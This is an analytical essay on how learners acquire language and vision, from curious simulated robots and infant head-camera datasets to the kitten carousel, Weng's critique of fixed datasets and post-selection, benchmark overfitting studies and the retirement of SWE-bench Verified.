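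The robot apparently applied the general rule to the exception before learning to treat it separately, which may explain the dip. Halfway through training, one robot's internal network code for "watch magenta pillar" lay among the codes for other "watch" commands. By the end, it had moved close to the codes for "be near" commands, as the swapped meaning required.

The robots recovered unevenly, averaging 51% success on the swapped commands by the end, with individual results ranging from 5% to 90%. Success on untrained commands averaged 74%, lower than in the main experiment.

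Tinker told OIST that the result was a complete surprise because nothing in the model was designed to handle exceptions. It is less surprising given earlier work that the paper cites. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland showed a similar dip in a network that learned English past tenses and had no body or curiosity. The robots show that the effect also appears when a learner acts on what it hears, but the study doesn't compare exceptions with and without curiosity, so it gives no reason to think curiosity causes the dip.

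The robots also learned the commands they were trained on before they could generalise to untrained ones. Tinker and colleagues compare this to Michael Tomasello's theory that children first use each verb in a few fixed phrases. The comparison is reasonable, but most learning systems do better on what they have practised, so the similarity is weak evidence that robots and children learn in the same way.

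### How much experience the robot needed

The study opens by contrasting infants, who generalise from little experience, with language models, which need billions of words. The robot is harder to place in this contrast.

| | Simulated robot | Child | Language model trained on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language received | 60,000 commands of three words each, plus the tutor's feedback | Several million words a year | Billions of words or more |
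| Experience of acting | Up to 1.8 million steps | Continuous from birth | None |
| Feedback | A reward for success, and a tutor who names every goal achieved | Varied responses from other people | The next word in the text |
| What it learns | 180 commands in one arena | A whole language | To write about almost any subject |

The robot's commands totalled 180,000 words, far fewer than a language model trains on, but the language it learned was also far smaller. It practised each of the 60 training commands about 1,000 times on average. After every trial, the program trained on 32 trials drawn from the latest 256, so it used each trial about 32 times. Tinker and colleagues acknowledge that their robot learned slowly. In an experiment they cite, infants of 10 to 11 months generalised from just four examples, under favourable conditions.

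Even the size of the robot's experience depends on how one counts it. The total is 180,000 words, or as many as 5.4 million if one counts the command each time it was repeated, which was at every step. The 1.8 million steps would amount to 500 hours, or about six weeks of a toddler's waking life, if each step represented one second, but only 50 hours if each represented a tenth of a second.

The robot and a child also start from different points. An infant has months of seeing, moving and dealing with people before learning to combine words, as well as whatever evolution has built in. The robot had to learn to see and steer during the same trials in which it learned its commands, so its total overstates how much practice the language alone required. But it had advantages that a child lacks, such as a tutor who named every success correctly. Jun Tani, the senior researcher in both studies,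 told OIST that the robots "are not thinking like children" and that children's language environments are far denser.

The comparison with language models is even weaker, because no language model attempted the same task. OIST accepts that the arm network "cannot be meaningfully compared on effectiveness" with language models, since it serves a different purpose. The results show that a network can learn to recombine a few words through action, without a huge collection of text, but not that it needs less experience than a language model would to reach the same ability.

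A system can also learn from a small amount of data without being curious. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, 2025) describes a system for simulated robot tasks that produced behaviours absent from its initial training data of only 350 labelled recordings. Its instructions already divided each task into parts, while Tinker's robots had to discover for themselves how verbs, colours and shapes combine.

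A more direct test of the case against static training, which Tinker and colleagues did not run, would be to record everything a curious robot senses and does, then train a second network on the recordings without letting it act. If the second network followed commands it had not been trained on as well as the curious robot did, the benefit would lie in the data that curiosity collects, and engineers could reuse those data for other robots. If it did worse, that would be evidence that a learner gains something from choosing its own actions.

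## Models trained on infants' own recordings

Researchers have fitted infants with small head cameras, recorded what the children see and hear, and trained networks on the recordings. This is similar to training a second network on the recordings of Tinker and colleagues' curious robots, which they did not do. The child decided where to look and what to pick up, but the network learns from a fixed recording. If it fails to learn something that children learn, the cause could be the lack of action, the learning method, or something the camera missed.

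### What the cameras record

*A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) uses recordings from a 22-gram camera that infants wore on a headband, low on the forehead. Researchers taught the parents to operate it and asked them to record 6 to 8 hours of daily life with no experimenter in the home. Families in another project, SAYCam, recorded about two hours a week, according to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025).

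| Recordings | Children | Ages | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAYCam | 3 | 6 to 32 months | About 500 hours |
| Homeview and related home videos | About 100 | Up to 24 months | About 500 hours |
| BabyView, 2025 release | Just over 30 | 5 months to 5 years | About 865 hours |
| Toy play with eye trackers | 38, each with a parent | 12 to 24 months | About 15 minutes each |

A head camera shows what is in front of a child but not where the child is looking. Chen Yu's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin therefore has both children and parents wear eye trackers with three cameras, one for each eye and one facing outwards. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes the laboratory as a furnished apartment with nearly 30 more cameras in its walls and ceiling. Yu first tried the method on his own children and found that they often could not see what he was pointing at.

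The recordings look different from the photographs on which most networks train. Toddlers have short arms and bring things close to their faces, so a toy they are looking at often fills more than a fifth of the view. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* notes that toddlers tend to hold a long object side-on and turn it, which produces a series of connected views of one shape. Faces are prominent in early infancy, and hands become prominent later. Infants also see a few things very often, such as the same cup every day instead of many different cups.

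### Learning words from one child

In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one SAYCam child, paired with transcripts of what people said. It has one part that turns a video frame into a list of numbers, v, and another that does the same for an utterance, u. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give the quantity that training reduces for each frame i:

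loss = −log [exp(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ)].

Here vᵢ·uⱼ measures how similar the frame is to utterance j, and τ is fixed at 0.07. Suppose a frame shows a ball while somebody says "throw the ball". If its similarity to that utterance is 0.5, and its similarities to two others are 0.3 and 0.2, the fraction in brackets is 0.93 and the loss is 0.07. If all three were equally similar, the fraction would be a third and the loss 1.10. Training therefore raises the similarity between frames and utterances that occurred together and lowers it for other pairs. One pairing is weak evidence, because the child may have been looking at a dog when somebody said "ball", but over many utterances "ball" occurs with balls more often than by chance.

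In the test, the network received a word and four frames from the child's videos and had to choose the frame that matched. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 common categories, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP, a much larger model trained on images and text from the web, scored 66.7% on the same test. The comparison slightly favors the small network, which had trained on video of this child's home, but 61 hours of video was clearly enough to learn many common nouns. The network did only modestly well on 64 categories from outside the kind of data it was trained on.

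Vong and Lake then used speech recognition to transcribe the rest of SAYCam. A network trained on entirely different videos of the same child scored 57.1% on the original test. Training on about 3.5 times as much data as the 2024 model used raised the score only to 63.2%. They also trained separate networks for all three children and tested them on 41 categories. The best scores for the three children's networks were 51%, 49% and 43%. The parents of the child whose networks scored lowest often talked to each other about things the camera didn't show.

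That mismatch between speech and sight seems to be common. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EgoBabyVLM* with a network that scores how well a picture fits a piece of text. They compared the scores of real and shuffled pairs on a scale from 0 (the two sets of scores look the same) to 1 (they do not overlap). They then trained two kinds of model on similar amounts of several types of data. One learned by matching, like Vong's, and the other by producing captions. They tested the models on about 3,700 questions about nouns, adjectives and grammar, where guessing would score 50%.

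| Training data | Match between words and pictures | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView (863 hours) | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

These scores do not contradict the 2024 result, because the tests were very different. Vong and colleagues tested the most common nouns, using frames from the child's own surroundings. Lin and colleagues tested both rare and common words, using realistic and cartoon pictures. The BabyView models may be able to match some familiar words to objects in familiar rooms, but little of that ability transferred to other pictures.

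Even when Lin and colleagues gave three quarters of the photographs the wrong captions, the matching model scored 61.2%, well above its score on BabyView. So a large share of irrelevant speech does not by itself prevent learning. Either far fewer than a quarter of the utterances in BabyView match the picture, or the video is also harder to learn from for other reasons.

### Learning to see from passive video

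Networks have done much better with vision. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a model on 868 hours of BabyView, about three months of a child's waking life. The model receives one complete frame and a tenth of the patches from another frame 150 to 450 milliseconds away, and predicts the missing patches. It can get the appearance of the scene from the complete frame and the movement from the few patches.

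Once the model is trained, the researchers use its predictions to answer questions for which it had no labels. To find the outline of a cup, they move one patch of the cup in the picture and let the model predict the remaining patches. The pixels that move with that patch belong to the cup. They also compare the views from two cameras to find which of two points is further away, and the model got this right more than 90% of the time. It followed moving points about as well as some systems trained with labels, and was close to perfect on most short tests of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or supports an object.

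A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks. So did one that went through that child's video only once, in order of age, with clips shuffled only within periods of up to a day, which is close to the conditions under which a child learns. However, the model does not learn the names of things or remember objects that go out of sight, and Aw and colleagues designed the procedure for each kind of judgement. They compare these procedures to circuits that evolution might have supplied.

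### Two interpretations

One conclusion from these studies is that networks can learn a surprising amount from passive data with ordinary learning methods. Networks that never moved learned to judge depth, follow motion and match common words with pictures from at most a few months' worth of experience. Better algorithms may then be all that is needed to raise the weak language scores. To test this, Lin and colleagues have set up a public competition whose entrants may train only on BabyView. They would treat a large improvement as evidence that the main obstacle is the learning method rather than the amount of data.

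But the child's own choices shaped the recordings. The child turned towards a toy, picked it up and perhaps held it still while a parent named it. On this interpretation, the network benefits from the child's actions, and the remaining gap shows what it loses by not acting itself. Lin and colleagues suggest that their models may lack social cues, such as pointing, and a connection between words and the effects of actions. They also suggest giving the models better attention to parts of the picture and a longer memory, neither of which requires the learner to act. It is impossible to tell from scores near chance which of these is missing.

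### How children shape their own data

The claim that children's behaviour produces useful data is easier to test, because researchers can compare recordings made in the same room. For *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning* (2018), Bambach, Crandall and colleagues recorded about 200 minutes of 26 toddlers and their parents playing with the same set of 24 toys, all wearing eye trackers. The researchers cropped the video around the point where each person was looking, then trained one set of networks on the toddlers' views and another on the parents'. They tested both on 3,072 clean photographs showing each toy from 128 viewpoints.

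The networks trained on toddlers' views recognised the toys much better, whatever the size of the cut-out. To find out why, Bambach and colleagues divided the toddlers' images into sets of equal size. Large views of toys worked better than small ones. A varied set worked better than a set of similar views, but the toddlers' natural mixture of many similar views and some unusual ones worked best. The networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the experiment shows which data helped them learn 24 new toys, but not how a network could learn to see from nothing.

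A model that learned names showed the same advantage. *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning* (2020) reports an accuracy of 16.1% after training on 200 naming events from infants' views, compared with 8.3% for parents' views. Part of the benefit comes from having a small body, which brings objects close to the eyes whether or not the child chooses well. *Active Object Manipulation Facilitates Visual Object Learning* (2019) tries to isolate the effect of the child's handling by separating images of toys held by the child, by a parent and by nobody.

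In *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of where to look affects learning. They cut small patches from the same toddler videos in three ways, following the child's real gaze, the centre of the camera image, or random points. Networks with no earlier training learned by giving similar codes to images that were close together in time. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on these codes to name the 24 toys. It was right 86.3% of the time with the toddlers' gaze, 83.8% with the centre of the image and 73.6% with random points.

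The child's choices also shaped what appeared at the centre of the image, because the child aimed the camera by turning towards a toy and often held the toy in front of it. This helps explain the small difference between real gaze and the centre. Random points are a weak baseline because they could miss the toys altogether. Using the whole image instead of small patches gave only 78.4%. Adults' gaze gave 85.1%, only slightly below the toddlers' score, though toddlers had a clear advantage when Yu and colleagues trained separate networks on a subset of 28 pairs. Toddlers looked longer at toys they were holding, which gave the network more time to connect different views of one toy.

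Children also influence which words they can learn. In a picture-book study that Oppenheimer describes, Yu's group found that a child's own pointing directed attention and reduced uncertainty about a word's meaning more than a parent's pointing did. Yu concludes that "our actions and interactions help create the right information to learn from". But children may point mostly at pictures they already find interesting or partly know, which would also make the names easier to learn.

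### Video in the order of development

As infants begin to sit, crawl and walk, their behaviour changes the data again. *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network benefits from seeing such data in developmental order. The training videos included 41 hours from infants aged 2 to 4 months, 42 hours from those aged 6 to 8 months and 40 hours from those aged 10 to 12 months. The network had to fill in hidden parts of short clips. One version trained on the youngest group first and another on the oldest first, with 5,000 steps per group, while a third trained on a mixture of ages throughout.

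Training on the infants' video in order from youngest to oldest gave the best results on three later tests of classifying actions and object movements, and the reverse order gave the worst. The youngest infants' video changes slowly and contains simple scenes. Most of the difference disappeared when Sheybani and colleagues used single frames, or when they selected images with a similar number of edges from every age. The order also mattered less as training went on, which fits the earlier evidence that a curriculum mainly saves time.

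Aw and colleagues found no such benefit from age order, but their single child was at least nine months old, already past the period that helped most. They also compared age order with shuffled video rather than with reverse order. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) adds infants' immature eyesight to the curriculum by starting with grey, blurred images and progressing to sharp, coloured ones. According to the study's conference abstract, networks that went through these stages before standard training were better at recognising objects and judging depth than networks with standard training alone. In both studies that found a benefit, the networks only watched, so infants' early limits can improve the training data even when the learner does not act.

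### The kitten carousel

The best-known attempt to separate seeing from acting is Held and Hein's 1963 experiment with kittens. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes how they raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a lit carousel. One kitten walked while a mechanism carried a second through equivalent movements, so both received much the same visual stimulation. After eight weeks, the researchers tested the kittens on a platform with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The active kittens distinguished between the two sides, but the passive kittens showed no sign of doing so.

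A follow-up made the comparison within a single kitten, which used one eye while it walked and the other while it was carried. It later avoided the drop when it used the first eye but not when it used the second. Passive kittens are therefore unlikely to have failed simply because they were weak or afraid to move, though a kitten might still have paid less attention while it was being carried.

Attention was a serious problem for the original conclusion. Other researchers had trouble repeating the result, and one group gave passive kittens toy cars to watch or let them operate a go-cart by lifting their heads. These kittens learned to distinguish depth without walking. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* raises another possibility, that the passive kittens saw the drop but had not learned which movements to make in response. Aw's model gives this explanation some support by showing that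 passive video contains enough information to judge depth. Walking may be needed for placing a paw safely but not for judging depth.

Bermejo and colleagues also argue that activity comes in degrees. A learner can start a movement, control it or monitor its effects, and the go-cart kittens did some of this without walking. Held's group tested adults wearing prisms that shifted their view to one side. The adults adapted when they walked, but not when somebody pushed them in a wheelchair or when they steered it themselves, so control alone was not enough in that experiment. However, other researchers found that people could adapt to such distortions without moving at all.

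### Separating the data from the action

A robot would allow a better-controlled version of the carousel experiment. The experimenters would record an active robot's sensory input and motor commands. They would also need three learners with the same design but different random starting weights.

| Learner | What it receives | What a difference from the active robot would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | The active robot's sensations, in the same order | Motor commands matter, or the data suited the active robot better |
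| Observer with commands | The same sensations and the motor commands | The data suited the active robot better |
| Observer of random movement | Sensations from a robot that moved at random | The active robot chose more useful data |

The experimenters would first test recognition, which requires no movement, and then give each learner a body and measure how much practice it needs to reach for things. Both tests are necessary because a learner could see as well as the active robot but still move much less skillfully, as may have been true of the passive kittens.

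If two copies of a program begin with the same weights, receive the same sensations and commands, and make the same updates, they will end up identical, even if only one has a body. The starting weights therefore have to differ, for a reason that does not apply to kittens. It also means that acting can help a program only by changing the data it receives. An active learner can look again at whatever it currently gets wrong, while an observer receives examples that suited another learner's mistakes. A recording also generally does not show what would have happened if the child had acted differently.

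Yu and colleagues come closest to running part of this test. They showed that the choice of data matters by changing how the same learner sampled the toddler's view. However, they did not compare a learner that had chosen its data with one that received the same data without choosing it. The carousel experiment made roughly that comparison in animals, but the experimenters could not match the animals' attention. A simulated infant such as MIMo could allow an exact match because a computer can replay every image and touch to a second learner.

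## The argument against fixed datasets and benchmarks

The networks that learned from infants' recordings had no influence on what the camera showed them next. Weng argues that this lack of influence makes training on a fixed dataset flawed in principle, however large the dataset. Other developmental roboticists object that such training leaves a system unable to check what it has learned or to find its own goals. Weng also criticises fixed benchmarks, which compare systems using test items and a scoring rule set in advance. In his view, the scores are misleading because of how researchers choose which results to report.

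### Data that cannot respond

In his first theorem, which he calls the "Big Data Flaw", Weng concludes that all static datasets violate a property of the real world. He calls this property sensorimotor recurrence, meaning that what an agent senses next depends on what it does. A robot that turns its head left will see a different image from one that turns right, so the next image is not available until the robot has acted. In a stored dataset, every image is available from the start.

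This is true, but it follows almost directly from the definition of a static dataset. It describes where the data came from and doesn't imply that a network can't learn from the data. Suppose a robot records 1,000 left turns and 1,000 right turns, with the images before and after each one. A network trained on the recording can learn to predict the result of either turn without moving. If the robot turned only left, the network has no examples of right turns and can't collect any. The harm therefore depends on what the recording leaves out. It may be small for judging depth, since Aw and colleagues' model learned to judge depth from passive video.

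The flaw matters more when the learner has to act. If a robot learns to drive down a corridor from recordings of perfect trips and makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, its chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A mistake may take it somewhere the recordings don't cover, where it has no example of how to get back. When SAIL went off course, its teacher could push it back and so give it that example. Engineers can add recoveries to a dataset too, but first they have to find out which mistakes the robot makes, usually by letting it drive.

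Weng argues that even sorting photographs involves action, because a person looks at a photograph through a series of eye movements, each of which brings a different part into sharp view. That is true of people, but a network can take in the whole photograph at once, and its answer has no effect on the next photograph. Weng has a stronger case when he concludes that researchers should not claim near-human performance for batch-trained networks, because the person and the network have solved different problems.

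He says researchers should still create and share datasets. He also acknowledges that the 2016 AIML Contest, which he cites in support of the Developmental Network, gave its teams stored data and so had the same flaw.

### How many examples a learner needs

Weng's second theorem concerns how many examples a learner needs. He describes vision as a series of levels, in which edges combine into lines, lines into fingers, and fingers into hands. If a feature at each level can combine k types of feature from the level below, a learner that treats every combination separately needs at least kˡ examples to learn level l. His smallest example is the logical rule OR, which has two inputs and a truth table of 2² = 4 rows. With k = 10, three levels require at least 1,000 examples and ten levels require at least 10 billion, more than any fixed dataset of labelled images could supply.

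A learner needs fewer examples if it can learn general rules. Suppose ten objects can each appear in ten places and at ten sizes. A learner that has to see every combination needs 1,000 examples. If it can learn that a cup remains a cup wherever it is and however large it looks, it may need only about 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Weng gives the same figures for his own method, which he says reduces kˡ to k × l.

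The arithmetic is sound, but the theorem applies only to learners without such rules. Weng largely assumes that networks trained on static datasets lack them, but there is good evidence that many have them. A convolutional network applies the same feature detectors across the whole image, so it doesn't have to relearn what an edge looks like at each position. The robot-arm network that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues trained on stored recordings could also plan many combinations of colour and action that it had never seen, as one would expect if it reuses parts.

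Weng's second objection is that people could never label enough images to teach a network all these rules, for instance by marking every object at every position. This was a reasonable worry about labelled photographs, but it has much less force against self-supervised learning, which needs no labels.

### Knowledge that a robot can check

Mobile robots have avoided obstacles for decades, usually by relying on a programmer's assumption that a short reading on a distance sensor means "obstacle". Stoytchev (2009), in *Some Basic Principles of Developmental Robotics*, points out that this assumption fails outdoors, where a laser rangefinder cannot distinguish grass from steel rods. The robot cannot discover the mistake because the assumption is hidden in its code. Stoytchev suggests that the robot test the object by driving into it slowly and checking whether it gives way.

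The example illustrates the verification principle, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in online essays in 2001. Under this principle, an AI system can acquire and keep knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. Stoytchev shortens it to "No verification, no learning" and derives other principles from it. Verification requires action, and action requires a body, so a learner must have one. What it learns also depends on its senses and history, so two robots with the same program may represent the same object differently. A robot should explore its own body first, because the body is the most predictable part of its surroundings and the easiest to check.

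The principle is an argument against labelling datasets. A network that learns "obstacle" from photographs people have labelled inherits their assumption about what an obstacle is, and can't test it by pushing objects. This is a practical weakness that robots can correct by trying things out.

The principle is hard to accept as a general limit on learning, though. Stoytchev treats it as self-evident and offers no test of it. People know many things they cannot check by acting. Stoytchev gives the example of a blind person, who can check that an object is soft but not that it is red. But blind people know that ripe tomatoes are red because others have told them, and they can use this knowledge in conversation. A network can also check some of what it learns without acting. One that predicts the next frame of a video can compare its prediction with the actual frame, although it cannot find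 out what would have happened if the camera had turned the other way.

The argument that verification requires a body is weaker still. A program that writes other programs can test them by running them, without arms or wheels. Stoytchev answers that the processor, memory and hard disk serve as the software's body. But if a computer counts as a body, every program has one, and the principle is no longer a reason to prefer robots.

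### A goal the learner did not choose

Oudeyer, who helped to design the Playground Experiment, objects to engineers choosing the objective for each new task before training begins. An engineer might choose the share of photographs labelled correctly, for example, and the system then improves on that measure. Children decide for themselves which goals to pursue and which skills to practise. On this view, a learner should find its own objectives rather than receive them from a benchmark.

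Suppose two robots each open a drawer on nine attempts out of ten. One learned from a reward that an engineer wrote for opening drawers. The other started with no such reward, discovered that drawers move, and practised. The second robot would probably be more useful in a room full of unfamiliar furniture, but a benchmark for opening drawers would give both robots the same score.

The objection is to what the score leaves out; the score may still accurately measure how well a robot opens drawers. Someone who wants a robot for one job has no reason to care who chose the goal. Developmental roboticists also rely on predefined tasks. Oudeyer's group compared its simulated robot with others on a set of recorded examples, and Tinker and colleagues counted how often their curious robots carried out 180 commands that the researchers had defined. Without a common measure, neither group could have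 shown that curiosity helped.

### Choosing the best of many networks

Weng's main complaint about benchmarks is a practice he calls post-selection. Researchers often train several versions of a network, compare them, and report only the best. The versions perform differently partly because of their random starting weights and the settings that the engineer chooses, such as how fast the network learns. Researchers may compare them on validation data, which they hold back from training for this purpose, or, worse, on the test data itself.

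Suppose 20 networks each have a true error of 20%, meaning that each would get a fifth of an endless supply of new images wrong. On a test of 1,000 images, chance makes their scores vary, with a standard deviation of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) ≈ 1.26 percentage points.

Suppose 20 networks each have a true error rate of 20% and are scored on 1,000 test images. The best of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations better than the mean, an error of about 17.6%. That network is no better than the others, and its error on new images will be about 20%. With 100,000 test images, the standard deviation is a tenth as large, and the best score will be about 19.8%.

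In Weng's example, an engineer tries three values for each of a network's ten settings, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Training each from 20 random starts produces nearly 1.2 million networks. The table shows the effect of chance if all of them had a true error of 20%.

| Networks compared | Best error on 1,000 images | Best error on 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 17.6% | 19.8% |
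| About 1.2 million | About 14% | About 19.4% |

These figures assume that the networks make their mistakes independently. Networks of similar design tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the effect of luck.

The usual remedy is to choose a network using the validation data, then measure it once on test images that weren't used to choose it. In the example, the chosen network would score 17.6% on the validation images but about 20% on the test images. This works only if the researchers keep the test images out of the choice, and Weng notes that they usually hold both sets themselves.

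Weng (2024), in *Misconduct in Post-Selections and Deep Learning*, makes a stronger claim, which he calls the Lost-Luck theorem. It states that the network with the best validation score has the same expected error on a future test as the others, and that the best estimate of this error is the average of all their validation scores. This is correct in the example above, where the networks are equally good.

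Weng's use of the average error of all trained networks to predict the error of the chosen one is wrong when some networks are better than others. Suppose ten networks have a true error of 10% and ten have a true error of 30%. On 1,000 validation images, the network with the lowest error will almost certainly come from the first group, with an error of about 8.5%. Its error on new images will be 10%, so the reported error is about 1.5 points too low, while Weng's average of 20% is 10 points too high. Weng proves that the average is the best guess about a network when nothing else is known about it, but he applies this result to a network chosen for its validation score, which is further information about that network.

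Weng's own experience suggests that networks do differ. He reports in his 2021 paper that when his group trained convolutional networks from different random starts, their accuracy on the training data ranged from 20% to 90%. Chance in the selection of images could not produce a range that wide on any reasonably large dataset, so choosing among those networks would have been sensible.

He also describes an extreme case of post-selection, a program that stores the training examples and guesses the labels of new ones. Its developer keeps trying different guesses until one version gets every validation label right. With ten validation images and two possible labels, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of guesses, one of which is entirely correct. On new images, that version would do no better than chance. A perfect validation score can therefore be worthless if the validation set is small and the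 developer can try unlimited versions. With thousands of images, no computer could try enough guesses.

### The charge of misconduct

Weng describes post-selection as misconduct. He calls it "cheating in the absence of a test", because researchers report errors on data that they used to choose the network, and he says they also hide the results of the networks that did worse. He makes this charge against almost all of machine learning, including the protein-folding program AlphaFold, ChatGPT, evolutionary methods and any system whose settings people tune by hand. He has submitted complaints to *Nature* and *Science*.

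Weng's 2024 paper contains no new experiments, and its charge is much broader than its evidence. Choosing the best of several networks is ordinary engineering, and it misleads nobody if researchers report the choice and measure the result on fresh data. Weng also suspects that some teams in the ImageNet image-recognition contests chose their networks using the test images, which the organisers released without labels more than two months before the 2012 deadline. One of his reasons is that the winning team's networks had an error about 0.1 percentage points lower on the test images than on the validation images, whereas choosing by validation score should produce the opposite. Even with tens of thousands of images in each set, chance alone could easily account for a difference that small.

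Weng is right that a single score hides useful information. If one network in 20 works well and the rest fail, readers need to know this before trying the method, as well as what resources it took to train all 20. Weng asks researchers to report the average error of all the networks they trained and the errors at five points in the ranking, including the best, the middle and the worst. They have already trained the networks, so this would take very little extra work.

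### Counting every error

Weng's alternative to the final test score is developmental error, the average of all the errors a learner makes from its first moment on. The learner can update this average as it goes, without storing the earlier errors:

ē(t) = ((t − 1)/t) × ē(t − 1) + (1/t) × e(t).

Here e(t) is the error at moment t and ē(t) is the average error so far. Suppose two learners each have four lessons, and a wrong answer counts as an error of 1 and a right one as 0.

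| Lesson | First learner's error | First learner's average | Second learner's error | Second learner's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

Both learners get the last lesson right, so they would get the same score on a test at the end. But the first made one mistake and the second made three, so their developmental errors are 0.25 and 0.75. This difference is worth measuring for a robot that learns in somebody's home, where each mistake may break something.

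The average is a fair measure only if the learners had comparable experience, since harder lessons produce more errors. Weng therefore wants competitors to share the same learning framework, training experience and computing resources. His claim of optimality depends on the same three conditions. He admits that no two physical robots will have quite the same experience, because they can't occupy the same place. For example, if two robots fight over a toy, one experiences winning and the other losing.

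Developmental error also requires somebody to know the right action at each moment. A teacher can supply it when a robot is steering down a corridor, but there is no right action for a robot that is choosing its own goals. Exploring would also raise such a robot's error, because it means trying things that often fail. Nor does the measure prevent post-selection, since a researcher could raise 20 robots and report only the one with the lowest lifetime error. Weng replies that Developmental Networks with the same experience and resources are practically equivalent, whatever their starting weights. That may make post-selection harmless for his own design, but researchers who use the measure on other designs could still report only their best result.

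### What happened on new tests

If years of post-selection had produced networks that did well on one set of images only by luck, those networks should do badly on another. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, using two of the most heavily used benchmarks. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 new images from the same photo-sharing website and a similar period, and had online workers check them under nearly the same instructions as before. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, they made a new test set of 2,000 images. They then retested published models spanning a decade.

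Every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But their ranking hardly changed, as a selection of the ImageNet results shows.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
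| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The relationship between the old and new scores was close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

A model that was ten points better on the old images was about 11 points better on the new ones. If later models had owed their lead to luck or to years of tuning on the old images, part of that lead should have disappeared on the new ones. The whole lead should have disappeared if the Lost-Luck theorem applied to these models, since they would all have had the same expected accuracy.

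Recht and colleagues think the scores fell mainly because the new images were slightly harder. They made three versions of the ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The versions differed in how many workers had picked each image as an example of its category. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for one version, 3.2 points lower for another, and 2.1 points higher for the third. They could not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the models' ranking unchanged.

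These results give Weng some support on a different point. On CIFAR-10, changing the images did not significantly affect people's average accuracy, but even the best network lost three percentage points. The networks had learned rules that worked on images they had never seen, though less dependably than people's.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues could separate the effect of tuning from that of harder images. They studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. Kaggle divides each test set into two parts, usually at random. During the competition, entrants see their scores on the public part and can adjust their models to improve those scores. Scores on the private part, which nobody sees until the end, decide the winner.

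One competition received more than 35,000 entries, which gave many chances for a lucky high score. Even so, public and private scores were close in nearly all the competitions. The highest-scoring entries showed some signs of tuning to the public part, but the effect was typically less than one percentage point. In most of the exceptions, the test set was very small (one had 90 public examples) or Kaggle had not split it at random into public and private parts. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, which fits the calculation for the 20 networks. Their results are the best direct evidence that post-selection does little damage when the test is large and the final score comes from data that nobody used to select a model.

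A benchmark score does not reliably predict how a model will do elsewhere. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists the familiar complaints that static tests narrow research and reward people for gaming them. In an article published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts these complaints but argues that benchmarks have worked anyway, because rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores do not. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web material, matching ImageNet's size but making it as different as they could in other ways. When they trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

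This is a stronger reply to Weng's complaint about luck than to Oudeyer's complaint about goals. ImageNot is another fixed dataset with a goal that people chose, so its rankings cannot show which design would learn best in a robot that acts for itself.

### When the answers are in the training data

Hardt also warns that rankings have become less stable for language models. Developers train them on huge amounts of internet text, and outsiders cannot tell whether that text included material like the test. A worse model may rank higher because its training text happened to include more of this material. Many benchmarks also combine scores on different tasks, and adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order at the top.

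A prominent coding test, SWE-bench Verified, failed in this way in 2026. It consists of 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended that other developers do the same.

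OpenAI had audited 138 problems that one of its models could not solve consistently, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82, even though experts had already checked the whole set in 2024. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description did not mention, so a model could solve the problem correctly and still fail. As with the robot that took every short sensor reading for an obstacle, the designers had built in an assumption that the system could not check. The faulty problems made up about 16% of the benchmark, and the best score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the remaining gap may have had little to do with the models' ability.

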